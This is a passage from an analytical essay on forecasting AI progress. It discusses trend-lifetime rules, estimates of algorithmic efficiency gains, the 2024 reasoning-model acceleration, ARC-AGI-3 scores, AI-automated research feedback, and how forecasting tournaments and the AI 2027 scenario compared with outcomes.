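| The scaling era since 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 42% |
| 5x growth for top language models since 2020 | 6 years | 25% | 45% |
| Faster progress since the first reasoning models | 2 years | 50% | 71% |

All four describe parts of the same history, so a forecaster can start in 2010 to sound calm or in 2024 to support an expectation of a crash.

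The formula also assumes a particular distribution of lifetimes. A more general version, for what statisticians call a Pareto distribution, is

1 − (T / (T + t))^a

The result above assumes that a is 1. If a is 2, the chance of the seven-year trend ending within two years rises to 40%, and if a is 0.5, it falls to 12%. Nothing about AI gives us a basis for choosing a value. The post itself raises the question of what assuming such a distribution would even mean for AI.

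The assumption that we observe a trend at a random moment is the most doubtful, because people tend to write about a trend when its latest points are impressive. OpenAI published its 3.4-month doubling time when the trend was about six years old, so under the rule it had an even chance of lasting until 2024, but it had already ended. METR published its seven-month doubling time in March 2025, again for a trend about six years old. Under the rule, the chance of a change within a year was 1/7, but the pace had probably already increased. Two cases chosen because they are famous can't refute the rule, but they suggest why it might overestimate how long trends that have just made the news will last. METR's case also shows that a trend can end by speeding up, and the rule doesn't predict the direction of a change.

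The examples in favour have a similar weakness. Astral Codex Ten lists people who predicted a bend too early, but doesn't set out to list those who missed one. A proper test would take many trends, note their ages on dates picked in advance, and count how many survived. Farmer and Lafond's study comes closest. They found that breaks happen but aren't large or common enough to ruin the forecasts, and that errors shrank as they used more years of data, up to 16. This partly supports trusting older trends more, at least for the costs of technologies that were improving.

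Still, the rule is a useful addition to extrapolation, which gives the date a milestone would arrive but not the chance that the trend lasts until then. The age of the trend gives a rough estimate of that chance. Take a 50% time horizon of 40 hours in September 2026 that doubles every 3.6 months, and a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Milestone | Date if the trend holds | Trend lasts that long, if 7 years old | If 2 years old |
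|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | Spring 2027 | 92% | 76% |
| One working year | Mid-2028 | 81% | 54% |

If the trend can end only by slowing or stopping, these figures are lower limits on the chance of reaching each milestone by its date. Progress could slow shortly before a milestone and still reach it a little late. For the nearer milestone, the forecast is fairly safe even with the pessimistic starting date.

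When forecasters know something about the causes of growth, they should use that instead of the rule. The rule gives a 25% chance that 5x growth in training compute ends by autumn 2028. But about a third of the past growth came from longer training runs, which will probably reach their useful limit around 2027. Unless developers buy chips faster to compensate, the chance of a slowdown by 2028 is much higher than 25%.

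## Which method copes better with sudden algorithmic gains?

A trend can also break because progress speeds up. In AI, a better algorithm can cause this within months, because it reduces the compute needed for a given result without requiring a new data centre. The size of the resulting forecast error depends on how fast algorithms normally improve, and estimates of that rate range from about 2x to 60x a year.

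### Measuring algorithmic progress

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to fix a level of performance and track how much compute it takes to reach it. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) trained later designs until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. EfficientNet, a 2019 design, needed 44 times less compute, because it took 22 times fewer passes through the training images and each pass needed half as much arithmetic. From 2012 to 2019, the compute required halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7x a year. The low rate in Bio Anchors comes from this study.

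The 44-fold gain depends partly on choices that have little to do with algorithms. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. The pace also varied by task. In machine translation, the compute needed for a fixed result fell 61-fold in three years.

Hernandez and Brown thought their method underestimated progress, because it starts measuring only once somebody has achieved a result. Nobody knows how much compute the methods of 2011 would have needed to match AlexNet, so the method leaves out the improvement that AlexNet itself made. It therefore misses some of the most sudden gains.

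For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used mostly published results. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with scores for predicting standard texts. Then they took a scaling law like DeepMind's and let each parameter and each token become more valuable over time:

effective parameters = N × e^(a × years)

effective data = D × e^(b × years)

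The best-fitting values of a and b implied that the compute needed for a given score halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is close to a 3x gain each year. The formula spreads progress evenly over time, so it can't show a jump even if one happened. A separate term was therefore added to estimate the gain from the transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all current language models. Switching to the transformer was equivalent to using 7.2 times as much compute, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7.

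A newer estimate comes from the paper behind Epoch's capability index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, wrote each model's capability as

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Models in one Llama family share a training recipe, so they have the same b, and the slope of a line through them gives k. The average k over three families was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

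Small errors in k change the estimate greatly because k is a divisor in the exponent. With the same rise in b, a k of 0.20 gives 4.4x a year and a k of 0.12 gives 12x. The three families had k values in this range, and the final estimate could be from 1x to 50x.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest figures. It measures how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to reach a capability level that has already been reached. For each level, the author fitted a line to the models that reached it with less compute than any before them. The median rate across these lines was 16x a year, and a weighted average was 60x. The author expected 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

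| Estimate | Performance held fixed | Period | Improvement a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy on images | 2012–2019 | 1.7x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Predicting standard texts | 2012–2023 | 3x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability across many benchmarks | to 2025 | 6x (1x to 50x) |
| MIRI | Several levels of a capability index | 2023–2025 | 16x to 60x |

### Why the estimates differ so much

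Part of the spread comes from asking different questions. A developer who wants to catch up can use distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a large one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capability with 3% of its training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities but does little to speed up the arrival of new ones. MIRI's rates are therefore relevant to a regulator who wants to know how soon a small company could copy a dangerous ability, but would mislead one who wants to know when that ability will first appear.

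Short data series make trend estimates noisier. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. Treated as a monthly trend, that difference implies that algorithms improve 5¹²-fold a year, or about 240 million times. That rate is implausible, but the same kind of coincidence can distort a trend fitted to three or four models and be harder to notice.

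The 2024 estimate, which comes from one of the more elaborate statistical models, has its own problem because it assumed that every developer had equally good algorithms at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that dropping this assumption could lower the growth rate by as much as a factor of nine. None of the estimates cleanly separates better algorithms from better data, on which companies now spend billions of dollars. The Epoch post, whose author also worked on the 2024 estimate, gives a guess that software as a whole improves about 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4x in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

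If compute grows 5x a year, effective compute grows 10x a year at the lower end of Epoch's interval and 250x at the upper end, which is an uncomfortably wide range for a forecast.

### A few large changes that depend on scale

A steady average could come from hundreds of small improvements or from a few big ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by removing individual improvements from small transformers and measuring how much more compute the models then needed. Most of the improvements raised compute efficiency by less than 2x. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch to transformers, gave an estimated total of 21.7x over an LSTM, the leading design before 2017, but measuring the combined gain directly gave only 7.9x.

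That is tiny next to the 22,000x that the 2024 study implied for roughly a decade. Gundlach and colleagues found most of the difference when they made the models larger. A transformer's advantage over an LSTM grew from 7.9x to 29x as they raised the level of performance that both had to reach. Extending these curves to the compute of notable models in 2023 gave:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
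|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352x |
| Scaling data and parameters equally | 3.7x |
| All the changes that don't depend on scale | 2.6x |
| Total | about 3,400x |

The first two account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total might be only 20x.

The largest transformer in these scaling experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the researchers extended their curves by about five orders of magnitude. They also tested few ways of making LSTMs scale better, because hardly anyone has worked on that since 2017. The exact multipliers are therefore very uncertain, but the gap between transformers and LSTMs did widen within the range they measured.

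If gains do depend on scale, multiplying compute by a separate algorithmic factor can give wrong results. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the advantage of modern transformers over LSTMs grows 63% a year only because developers keep training larger models. Compared with a simpler transformer, the same models have a constant 2x advantage, so measured algorithmic progress is zero.

As a rough calculation, suppose the 63% annual algorithmic gain comes entirely from compute growing 4.1x a year, the rate for notable models. Effective compute then grows 4.1 × 1.63, or 6.7x a year. If compute growth falls to 2x a year, a forecaster who treats algorithms as independent will expect 2 × 1.63, or 3.3x. But the algorithmic gain would also slow, to about 1.27x, so effective compute would grow only 2.5x. Under this assumption, limits on power or chips would slow capability growth both directly and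 by slowing algorithmic progress.

### Converting a jump into years

Calling a gain "tenfold" doesn't show how much it changes a date. For that, we need to compare it with ordinary growth. If effective compute normally grows by a factor of g each year, a one-off gain of J is worth

years of trend = log J / log g

| Gain | At 2.5x a year | At 15x a year | At 50x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 9 months | 3 months | 2 months |
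| 7.2x (the transformer) | 2.2 years | 9 months | 6 months |
| 10x | 2.5 years | 10 months | 7 months |
| 1,000x | 7.5 years | 2.6 years | 1.8 years |

The first column uses Davidson's original growth rate for effective compute. The second combines compute growing 5x with algorithms improving 3x, and the third uses Epoch's guess of 10x for software. A breakthrough that would have greatly changed a forecast made with the slow rates of 2020 shifts a forecast made with current rates by less than a year.

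The number of years of progress a sudden gain is worth also depends on the trend it is compared with. Ho and colleagues (2024) equate the transformer with nearly two years of algorithmic progress because they compare the gain with algorithmic progress alone. The same 7.2x gain equals about nine months of combined growth in compute and algorithms. The combined trend is the right one for predicting when AI will reach a given capability, since both kinds of growth bring it closer.

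A forecaster also has to avoid counting jumps twice, because an average gain of 3x a year already includes past jumps. In an extreme case, all of that gain could come from one tenfold jump every 2.1 years, with no progress in between. Extrapolating the average would then be wrong about each month, but never by more than a factor of ten, or about ten months of growth at 15x a year. Extrapolation works only if new breakthroughs keep arriving at the old rate, as in the multiplied-sigmoid model of Ge and colleagues, but the forecaster doesn't need to know what they will be.

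After a jump, the forecast should continue from the new level, as Farmer and Lafond's random walk does and a regression line doesn't.

### The reasoning models of 2024

OpenAI's o1, the best-known early reasoning model, is the best recent test case. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o, o1's probable predecessor, would have needed about nine times as much pre-training compute to match o1 on a set of graduate-level science questions. Estimates for other models and tests ranged from 1x to 100x, with a middle estimate of 10x, although reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute used.

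Part of the compute behind these gains had moved from training to use, so measures of training compute don't include it. Anthropic's first reasoning model produced 10 to 20 times as much text when it used extended thinking, which accounted for roughly half of its gain. Improvement also varied by task. About 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch checked showed essentially no improvement, while competition mathematics improved enormously.

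By the conversion above, a tenfold gain should have put capability about ten months ahead. The scores from the 2025 study by Ho and colleagues allow a rough check. The researchers estimate that capability rose by 0.352 units a year before the pace changed. The table extends that rate from GPT-4, which scored 1.60 in March 2023.

| Model | Release | Score | Earlier trend | Ahead or behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
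| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 1.81 | 2.05 | 8 months behind |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 2.16 | 2.13 | 1 month ahead |
| o1 | December 2024 | 2.28 | 2.22 | 2 months ahead |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.51 | 2.34 | 6 months ahead |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.65 | 2.44 | 7 months ahead |

Between June and September 2024, the best of these models went from eight months behind the line to one month ahead of it, a jump of about nine months. The inputs are too rough to justify expecting such a close match to the predicted ten. GPT-4 was also unusually strong for its date, so a line that starts there is hard for later models to keep up with. Anyone who had drawn it in 2023 would have been nearly right about o1, partly because an unexpected gain from reasoning models made up for unexpectedly slow progress in the year after GPT-4.

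The lead kept growing after the initial jump, so the slope had changed as well. A one-off jump would have left later models about a month ahead. On the ECI, the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. That comparison exaggerates the break, because developers moved their best people and much of their compute to reasoning, and non-reasoning models might have improved faster otherwise. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* compares periods instead of model types, and estimates that the frontier rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. Epoch warns that scores from before 2023 are especially uncertain, so the older slope is the less certain of the two.

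The statistical break falls in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-mini. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a similar but smaller acceleration of 40% in METR's time horizon, dated to October 2024. Because there are so few frontier models, either date could be off by several months. If the April date is right, something other than reasoning models had already begun to speed up progress.

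A change of slope does more damage to a forecast than a jump because the error keeps growing. A jump worth ten months of progress leaves the forecast ten months behind, however many years pass. But someone who expected 8 points a year when the true figure was 15 would be 7 points too low after one year, or about six months behind at the new pace, and 35 points too low after five years, or more than two years behind.

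### Did anyone see it coming?

Extrapolation missed the break in the trend that came with the first reasoning models. When Ho and colleagues extended the trend as it stood at the start of September 2024, just before those models appeared, their forecast for the following year was slightly too low. They had chosen that date to be as unfavourable as possible, so an error this small is a fairly good result.

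In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Cotra's report allows for breakthroughs by separating steady improvement from the chance that a new idea makes an infeasible training run feasible. But the passage gives no date for one, and comparisons with brains or genomes could not have predicted that language models would get much better at mathematics in late 2024. Erdil used reasoning models as an example of the jumps that extrapolators miss, but he was writing six months after they appeared.

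Another kind of analogy would have better predicted the size of the gain. Epoch's list of estimates includes a 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues of techniques that improve a model after its main training. Individual techniques usually improved a model as much as a 5x to 30x increase in training compute would. Anyone who used them as a reference class would have guessed, correctly, that the next important technique would be worth something like 10x. But many of the earlier techniques helped only on narrow tasks, so the same reference class would have underestimated how widely reasoning applied. It would also have given no reason to expect the slope of the trend to change.

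For this break, the trend gave a good forecast of capability one year ahead, and a reference class could have given the size of the gain, but neither gave the date.

### ARC-AGI-3: a jump or a steep test?

Some jumps on capability charts come from the test used to measure capability. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that AI systems must solve without instructions, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles.

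The percentage of successes is a poor scale for extrapolation. A straight line through the first months of near-zero scores would have put success decades away. On the S-shaped curve that Epoch uses for its index, equal gains in capability produce equal changes in the log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)).

| Date | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 0.5% | −5.3 |
| July 2026 | 30.2% | −0.8 |
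| September 2026 | 62.7% | 0.5 |

Log-odds rose by 4.5 by July and by only 1.4 after that, even though the second step added more percentage points. The total rise of 5.8 took about half a year, during which the ECI would normally gain 6 or 7 points. If each ECI point adds around 0.9 to the log-odds on this benchmark, normal ECI growth is enough to explain the rise without a jump in ability.

That would be a steep benchmark, with scores rising from 10% to 90% within about five ECI points, or four months of ordinary progress. Ho and colleagues explain that the slope depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If most of the puzzles require the same few skills, models will fail nearly all of them until they have those skills, then soon pass most of them.

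A general jump in ability should also appear on other tests. Epoch still describes the ECI frontier as rising linearly since the first reasoning models, which favours the steep benchmark as the explanation. That doesn't rule out a sudden gain in the skill of exploring unfamiliar environments, which could easily go unnoticed in an index that combines dozens of tests.

Scores also depend on the harness, the software around the model. On the same day that Astra scored 62.7%, it scored 99.9% with another harness, which used features that OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context. In log-odds, that difference is larger than the whole improvement since March, though log-odds exaggerate small differences close to 100%. A forecaster who mixed results from the two harnesses would see a jump that came from the harness rather than the model.

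### How often do technologies jump?

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has built a reference class for sudden progress. *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) covers nearly 40 technological trends, such as the length of bridges and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It measures each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate and calls a jump large if it exceeds a century.

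Ten events passed that test on reliable data, among them the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first nuclear weapons. Another 53 were smaller or less certain. On average, a trend had about one large jump per thousand years. This rate is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

Reasoning models fall far short of this standard, since a jump of nine months is less than a tenth of the ten years that AI Impacts used as its lower threshold. But the standard is much harder to meet in a fast-moving field. When effective compute grows 15x a year, a ten-year jump means a gain of nearly twelve orders of magnitude, and a century means 118. Bridges had been getting longer so slowly that one ambitious design could add as much length as a century of normal progress. The base rate is a good reason to doubt a forecast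 that relies on a new idea saving ten years. It contains almost no information about gains worth ten months, for which past improvements in machine learning are a better reference class.

AI Impacts also counted jumps in level, and the break of 2024 did most of its damage by changing the slope.

### When AI does the research

The largest possible change of slope would come from AI systems improving AI. Epoch AI describes the usual model of this feedback, in which the central number is r. If doubling all the research ever done on algorithms doubles their efficiency, r is 1, and if it quadruples their efficiency, r is 2.

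Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and the research it does each month grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency. Each doubling of cumulative research then takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time, and progress accelerates until something else limits it. The feedback fades if r is 0.8, because each doubling then takes 15% longer. The difference in r between these two outcomes is modest and can't be seen in any present trend.

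Published estimates of r range from below 1 to above 1. They are based on how much progress past research effort produced, so this forecast extrapolates from human researchers and assumes by analogy that automated researchers will get the same returns.

Evidence on algorithmic progress could raise or lower estimates of r. Several estimates are based on software improving 3x a year. Using 10x instead, with the same research effort, roughly doubles r, because ln 10 is about twice ln 3. But if much of the measured progress came from running a few good designs at larger scale, research effort explains less of it and r is lower. That source of progress would disappear on a fixed stock of chips, just when the feedback was supposed to start.

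Epoch's author now considers an explosive feedback loop less likely than before, but still gives about a 15% chance to roughly five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year. Better training data might avoid the bottleneck, since its benefits may depend less on scale. Automated researchers might also find designs that people have missed. I find the bottleneck argument persuasive as a reason to expect delay, but it relies heavily on experiments with very small models.

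So far the laboratories have measured only partial automation. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to make these ratings. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1 / (1 − 0.26), or 1.35, times as fast. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is higher, at 2x with a plausible range of 1.3x to 3x. It can be higher because AI also helps with the work that people lead. By the same formula, the last part of automation matters most, since the speed-up would be tenfold at 90% and a hundredfold at 99%, if compute for experiments didn't run short first.

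A forecaster who extends the current trend won't predict a sudden algorithmic gain, but might detect it soon after it happens. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of capability growth and found that their method detected it within two or three months under realistic conditions. However, it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations without any acceleration. If someone thinks there is a 10% chance that progress has just sped up, an alarm should raise that probability to only about 23%, even if the method always catches a real acceleration.

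## Whose forecasts have come true?

Most well-known AI forecasts are for dates that haven't arrived, so nobody can score them yet. The largest set in which some forecasts can be scored comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 experts on AI and other large-scale risks. They worked in teams that wrote down their reasons, which helps show which methods they used.

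### What would the largest training run cost?

In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar compares Cotra's 2020 model with forecasts of how much anyone would spend on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. The median superforecaster expected $35 million in 2024, while Cotra had assumed $1 billion for 2025. The superforecasters' median for 2050 implied that spending would then double only every 8.4 years, or grow 8.6% a year. In a second comparison, Hadshar gives a range of 6.4% to 11% for their annual growth forecasts.

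Estimates of what developers spent are rough. Epoch AI put the largest run of 2023 at $60 million, already more than the superforecasters had forecast for 2024. Llama 3.1 405B gives a minimum for 2024, since its 30.84 million chip-hours would have cost about $62 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Other companies may well have spent more. If the cost of the largest run grew at a constant percentage rate from $60 million in 2023 to the roughly $500 million that Grok 4 cost in 2025, it was about $170 million in 2024.

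| Forecast | For | Amount | Estimated cost | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster, 2022 | 2024 | $35 million | $60–170 million | 2 to 5 times too low |
| Median expert, 2022 | 2024 | $60 million | $60–170 million | up to 3 times too low |
| Cotra, 2020 | 2025 | $1 billion | $500 million | 2 times too high |

Cotra's forecast was closer than the superforecasters', especially when we compare the same year. At the superforecasters' own growth rate, their median forecast for the most expensive model would be $38 million in 2025, about one-thirteenth of what Grok 4 cost. It would be about $300 million in 2050, still less than xAI spent on Grok 4 in 2025.

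Cotra also had some luck. In 2020 she thought it quite likely that somebody would complete a $20 million run by the end of that year and an $80 million one by the end of 2021. Known runs stayed at around $10 million until 2022. She also counted unreleased models, so outsiders can't be sure she was wrong, but her projected spending looks much too high for the early years. In 2022, after technology shares fell, she became less confident that anyone would spend $1 billion by 2025.

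### Why the superforecasters went so low

Both sides considered OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling. Cotra thought $1 billion was consistent with it and within the means of companies like Google. One tournament team calculated that the largest run of 2021 would have to cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion to stay on that trend, but GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. The team also noted that continuing the trend would bring the cost to $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the biggest companies could pay.

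Their criticism of the trend was correct, but many forecasters then applied a modest multiplier to the current cost, which amounts to extrapolating from two or three flat years. The solar forecasters had made much the same mistake. Extrapolating from GPT-3's $4.6 million at 2.4x a year would have given a better forecast, about $370 million by mid-2025, but Cottier and colleagues didn't publish that growth rate until 2024.

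The teams also explained why they expected costs to stay low. DeepMind's scaling law implied that many large models had been trained on too little text for their size, and one team concluded that GPT-4 "will likely not be significantly larger than Chinchilla", a model DeepMind had trained to test the law. Others expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to reduce the cost of a training run. Compute became cheaper, but developers used it to train larger models.

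Forecasters with higher figures relied more on analogy. They looked at technology companies' budgets and the share of GDP that countries had spent on past megaprojects. These comparisons don't provide a growth rate, but they show that $35 million was far less than companies could afford. On this question, experts started with much higher figures than the superforecasters but lowered them during the discussion, ending up further from the eventual result.

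The superforecasters did better than Cotra on algorithmic progress, where more of them extended the past trend. The question used Hernandez and Brown's image-classification data, which showed a 44-fold gain in seven years. If that trend continued, the gain would reach 382-fold by 2024. Some forecasters made that calculation, while others argued that such high rates usually revert to the mean. The median forecast implied that the compute needed would halve every 1.6 years, while Cotra assumed 2 to 3.5 years for a transformative model. Both were too slow by Epoch AI's December 2022 estimate of 0.75 years. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Cotra, who was forecasting progress on a much broader task.

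These errors matter because small differences in inputs add up over decades. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' medians into Cotra's model, its median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. Different forecasts of spending growth contributed most to this shift.

### How much compute would it use?

A tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus included a more direct question about training compute. In early 2023, the median professional forecaster expected the largest training run of 2025 to take 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the median for the site's wider community was 6.6 × 10²⁵. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶, 17 times the professionals' median and 8 times the community's.

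Between 2023 and 2025, both groups expected compute to grow 2.1–2.3x a year, very close to the 2.3x that Epoch AI had estimated in 2022 for large-scale models. If the forecasters took their rate from that estimate, they extrapolated properly from a published trend, but their forecasts were far too low because the estimate used a small sample that included AlphaGo. Epoch's later rule for choosing models would have given them about twice the growth rate.

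The same professionals overestimated the fastest public supercomputer, expecting it to be more than twice as fast in 2025 as it was. A general reluctance to forecast fast growth in computing therefore doesn't explain why they underestimated AI.

### Thirty-eight resolved questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the persuasion tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how much probability each group had given to what happened in AI:

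| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more severely. Yet across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant.

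The climate questions help to explain this, because experts were more optimistic than superforecasters about technology there too. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when experts had expected $3.50 and superforecasters $4.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, when experts had expected 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million. The experts' optimism made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate, so someone who looked only at the AI questions might mistake it for skill.

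FRI also compared the participants with two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Individual forecasters didn't beat either rule. Taking the group's median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation.

This is the closest the tournament comes to testing a method, and it favours extrapolation over the mix of methods people used. But FRI explains that the simple rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Assuming no change would have failed badly on the AI benchmarks, so a good average over 38 questions doesn't show how either rule performs when progress is fast.

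The four AI results are also less informative than they look, because language models got better at reading, exams and mathematics for largely the same reasons. If the results were independent, multiplying the probabilities in the table would favour the experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1. If one underlying surprise explains all four, the ratio is closer to 2.5 to 1, which is the ratio between the averages.

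### Forecasting one year ahead

Forecasters did better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey in which 421 people predicted how AI would progress by the end of 2025. Most were recruited through AI Digest's newsletter and social media account. The starting values below include results for OpenAI's o3, which came out during the survey.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result |
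|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

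Half of these forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were already inclined to expect fast progress. But those who gave later dates did just as well on the survey, so this inclination doesn't fully explain the group's success. A person can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still doubt that high scores bring such machines much closer.

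Forecasters' written reasons give some support to extrapolation. Their forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, and Epoch AI attributes this partly to people who argued that the test was hard without extending its past scores. But extrapolation produced revenue forecasts that were too low. Many respondents extended growth of 2–3x a year, while revenue grew about 4.8x from a corrected starting value of $6.4 billion. Even 3x growth from that value would have given only $19.2 billion. Ajeya Cotra, who finished third, writes on her blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts were somewhat too high on benchmarks and far too low on revenue.

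The forecast for the programming benchmark may have been too high partly because some of the benchmark's tests were faulty. Epoch doubted that flawed problems had kept scores near 80%. But in February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected correct solutions. These make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model that solved every problem correctly without having seen the tests might score only around 84%, below the median forecast of 88%.

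### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys AI researchers, economists, superforecasters and others through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In late 2025 it asked them to forecast the best AI score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years ahead of the forecast.

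A reader's comment under the article makes this less impressive. GPT-5.2 solved five of the 15 test problems. Earlier models had together solved three of them, though none had solved more than one. With so few problems, a 95% interval around the score runs from about 12% to 62%, so luck could account for much of the gap. The forecast was still too low under the question's rules, which count the best score achieved.

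In April and May 2026, the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon for the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, but on 8 May, before it closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. An estimate of about 4 hours for the same model would exceed all three medians.

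The experts' median implies a doubling time of about 7.1 months from the opening of the survey, which is almost exactly METR's long-run trend for 2019–2025. Extrapolating from that trend would have produced the same forecast, though this doesn't prove that the experts did so. The faster doubling time of 4.2 months gives a time horizon of about 6 hours by the end of the year. If the experts did extrapolate, their problem was the same as with training compute, which years to extrapolate from.

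The panel's next forecast will be a clearer test. Its median expert expects an 80% horizon of 8 hours by 2030, and its median superforecaster expects one by 2028. A horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026, doubling every 4.2 months, would reach 8 hours before the end of 2026.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over all programming at a leading company and developing into superintelligence within 2027. The scenario includes enough numbers to check, and the group checked them in early 2026.

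The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares how fast each quantity moved with the pace predicted in the scenario. Overall progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. The scenario had the top SWE-bench Verified score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted.

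The overall grade depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concern compute, and most of those were on pace, so weighting every prediction equally raises the mean to 75%. The AI Futures Project prefers 65%, which comes from averaging within each category first. The scenario's 2027 starts 21 months after April 2025 and ends 33 months after it. Dividing those intervals by 0.65 moves that year to between late 2027 and mid-2029, and dividing them by 0.75 moves it to between August 2027 and December 2028.

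The accuracy of the time horizon forecast depends on which curve counts as the prediction. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the AI Futures Project's model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the published graph, which the project says contained an error. Readers in April 2025 could see only the published curve, so it seems fairer to judge the public forecast by the 0.66 figure and the model by the 1.04 figure.

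### The model behind the dates

The model has a deeper problem, which a year of results can't reveal. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when AI would be able to replace a company's programmers. They gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon starts at 15 minutes and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, so the time needed for n doublings, in months, is

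4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

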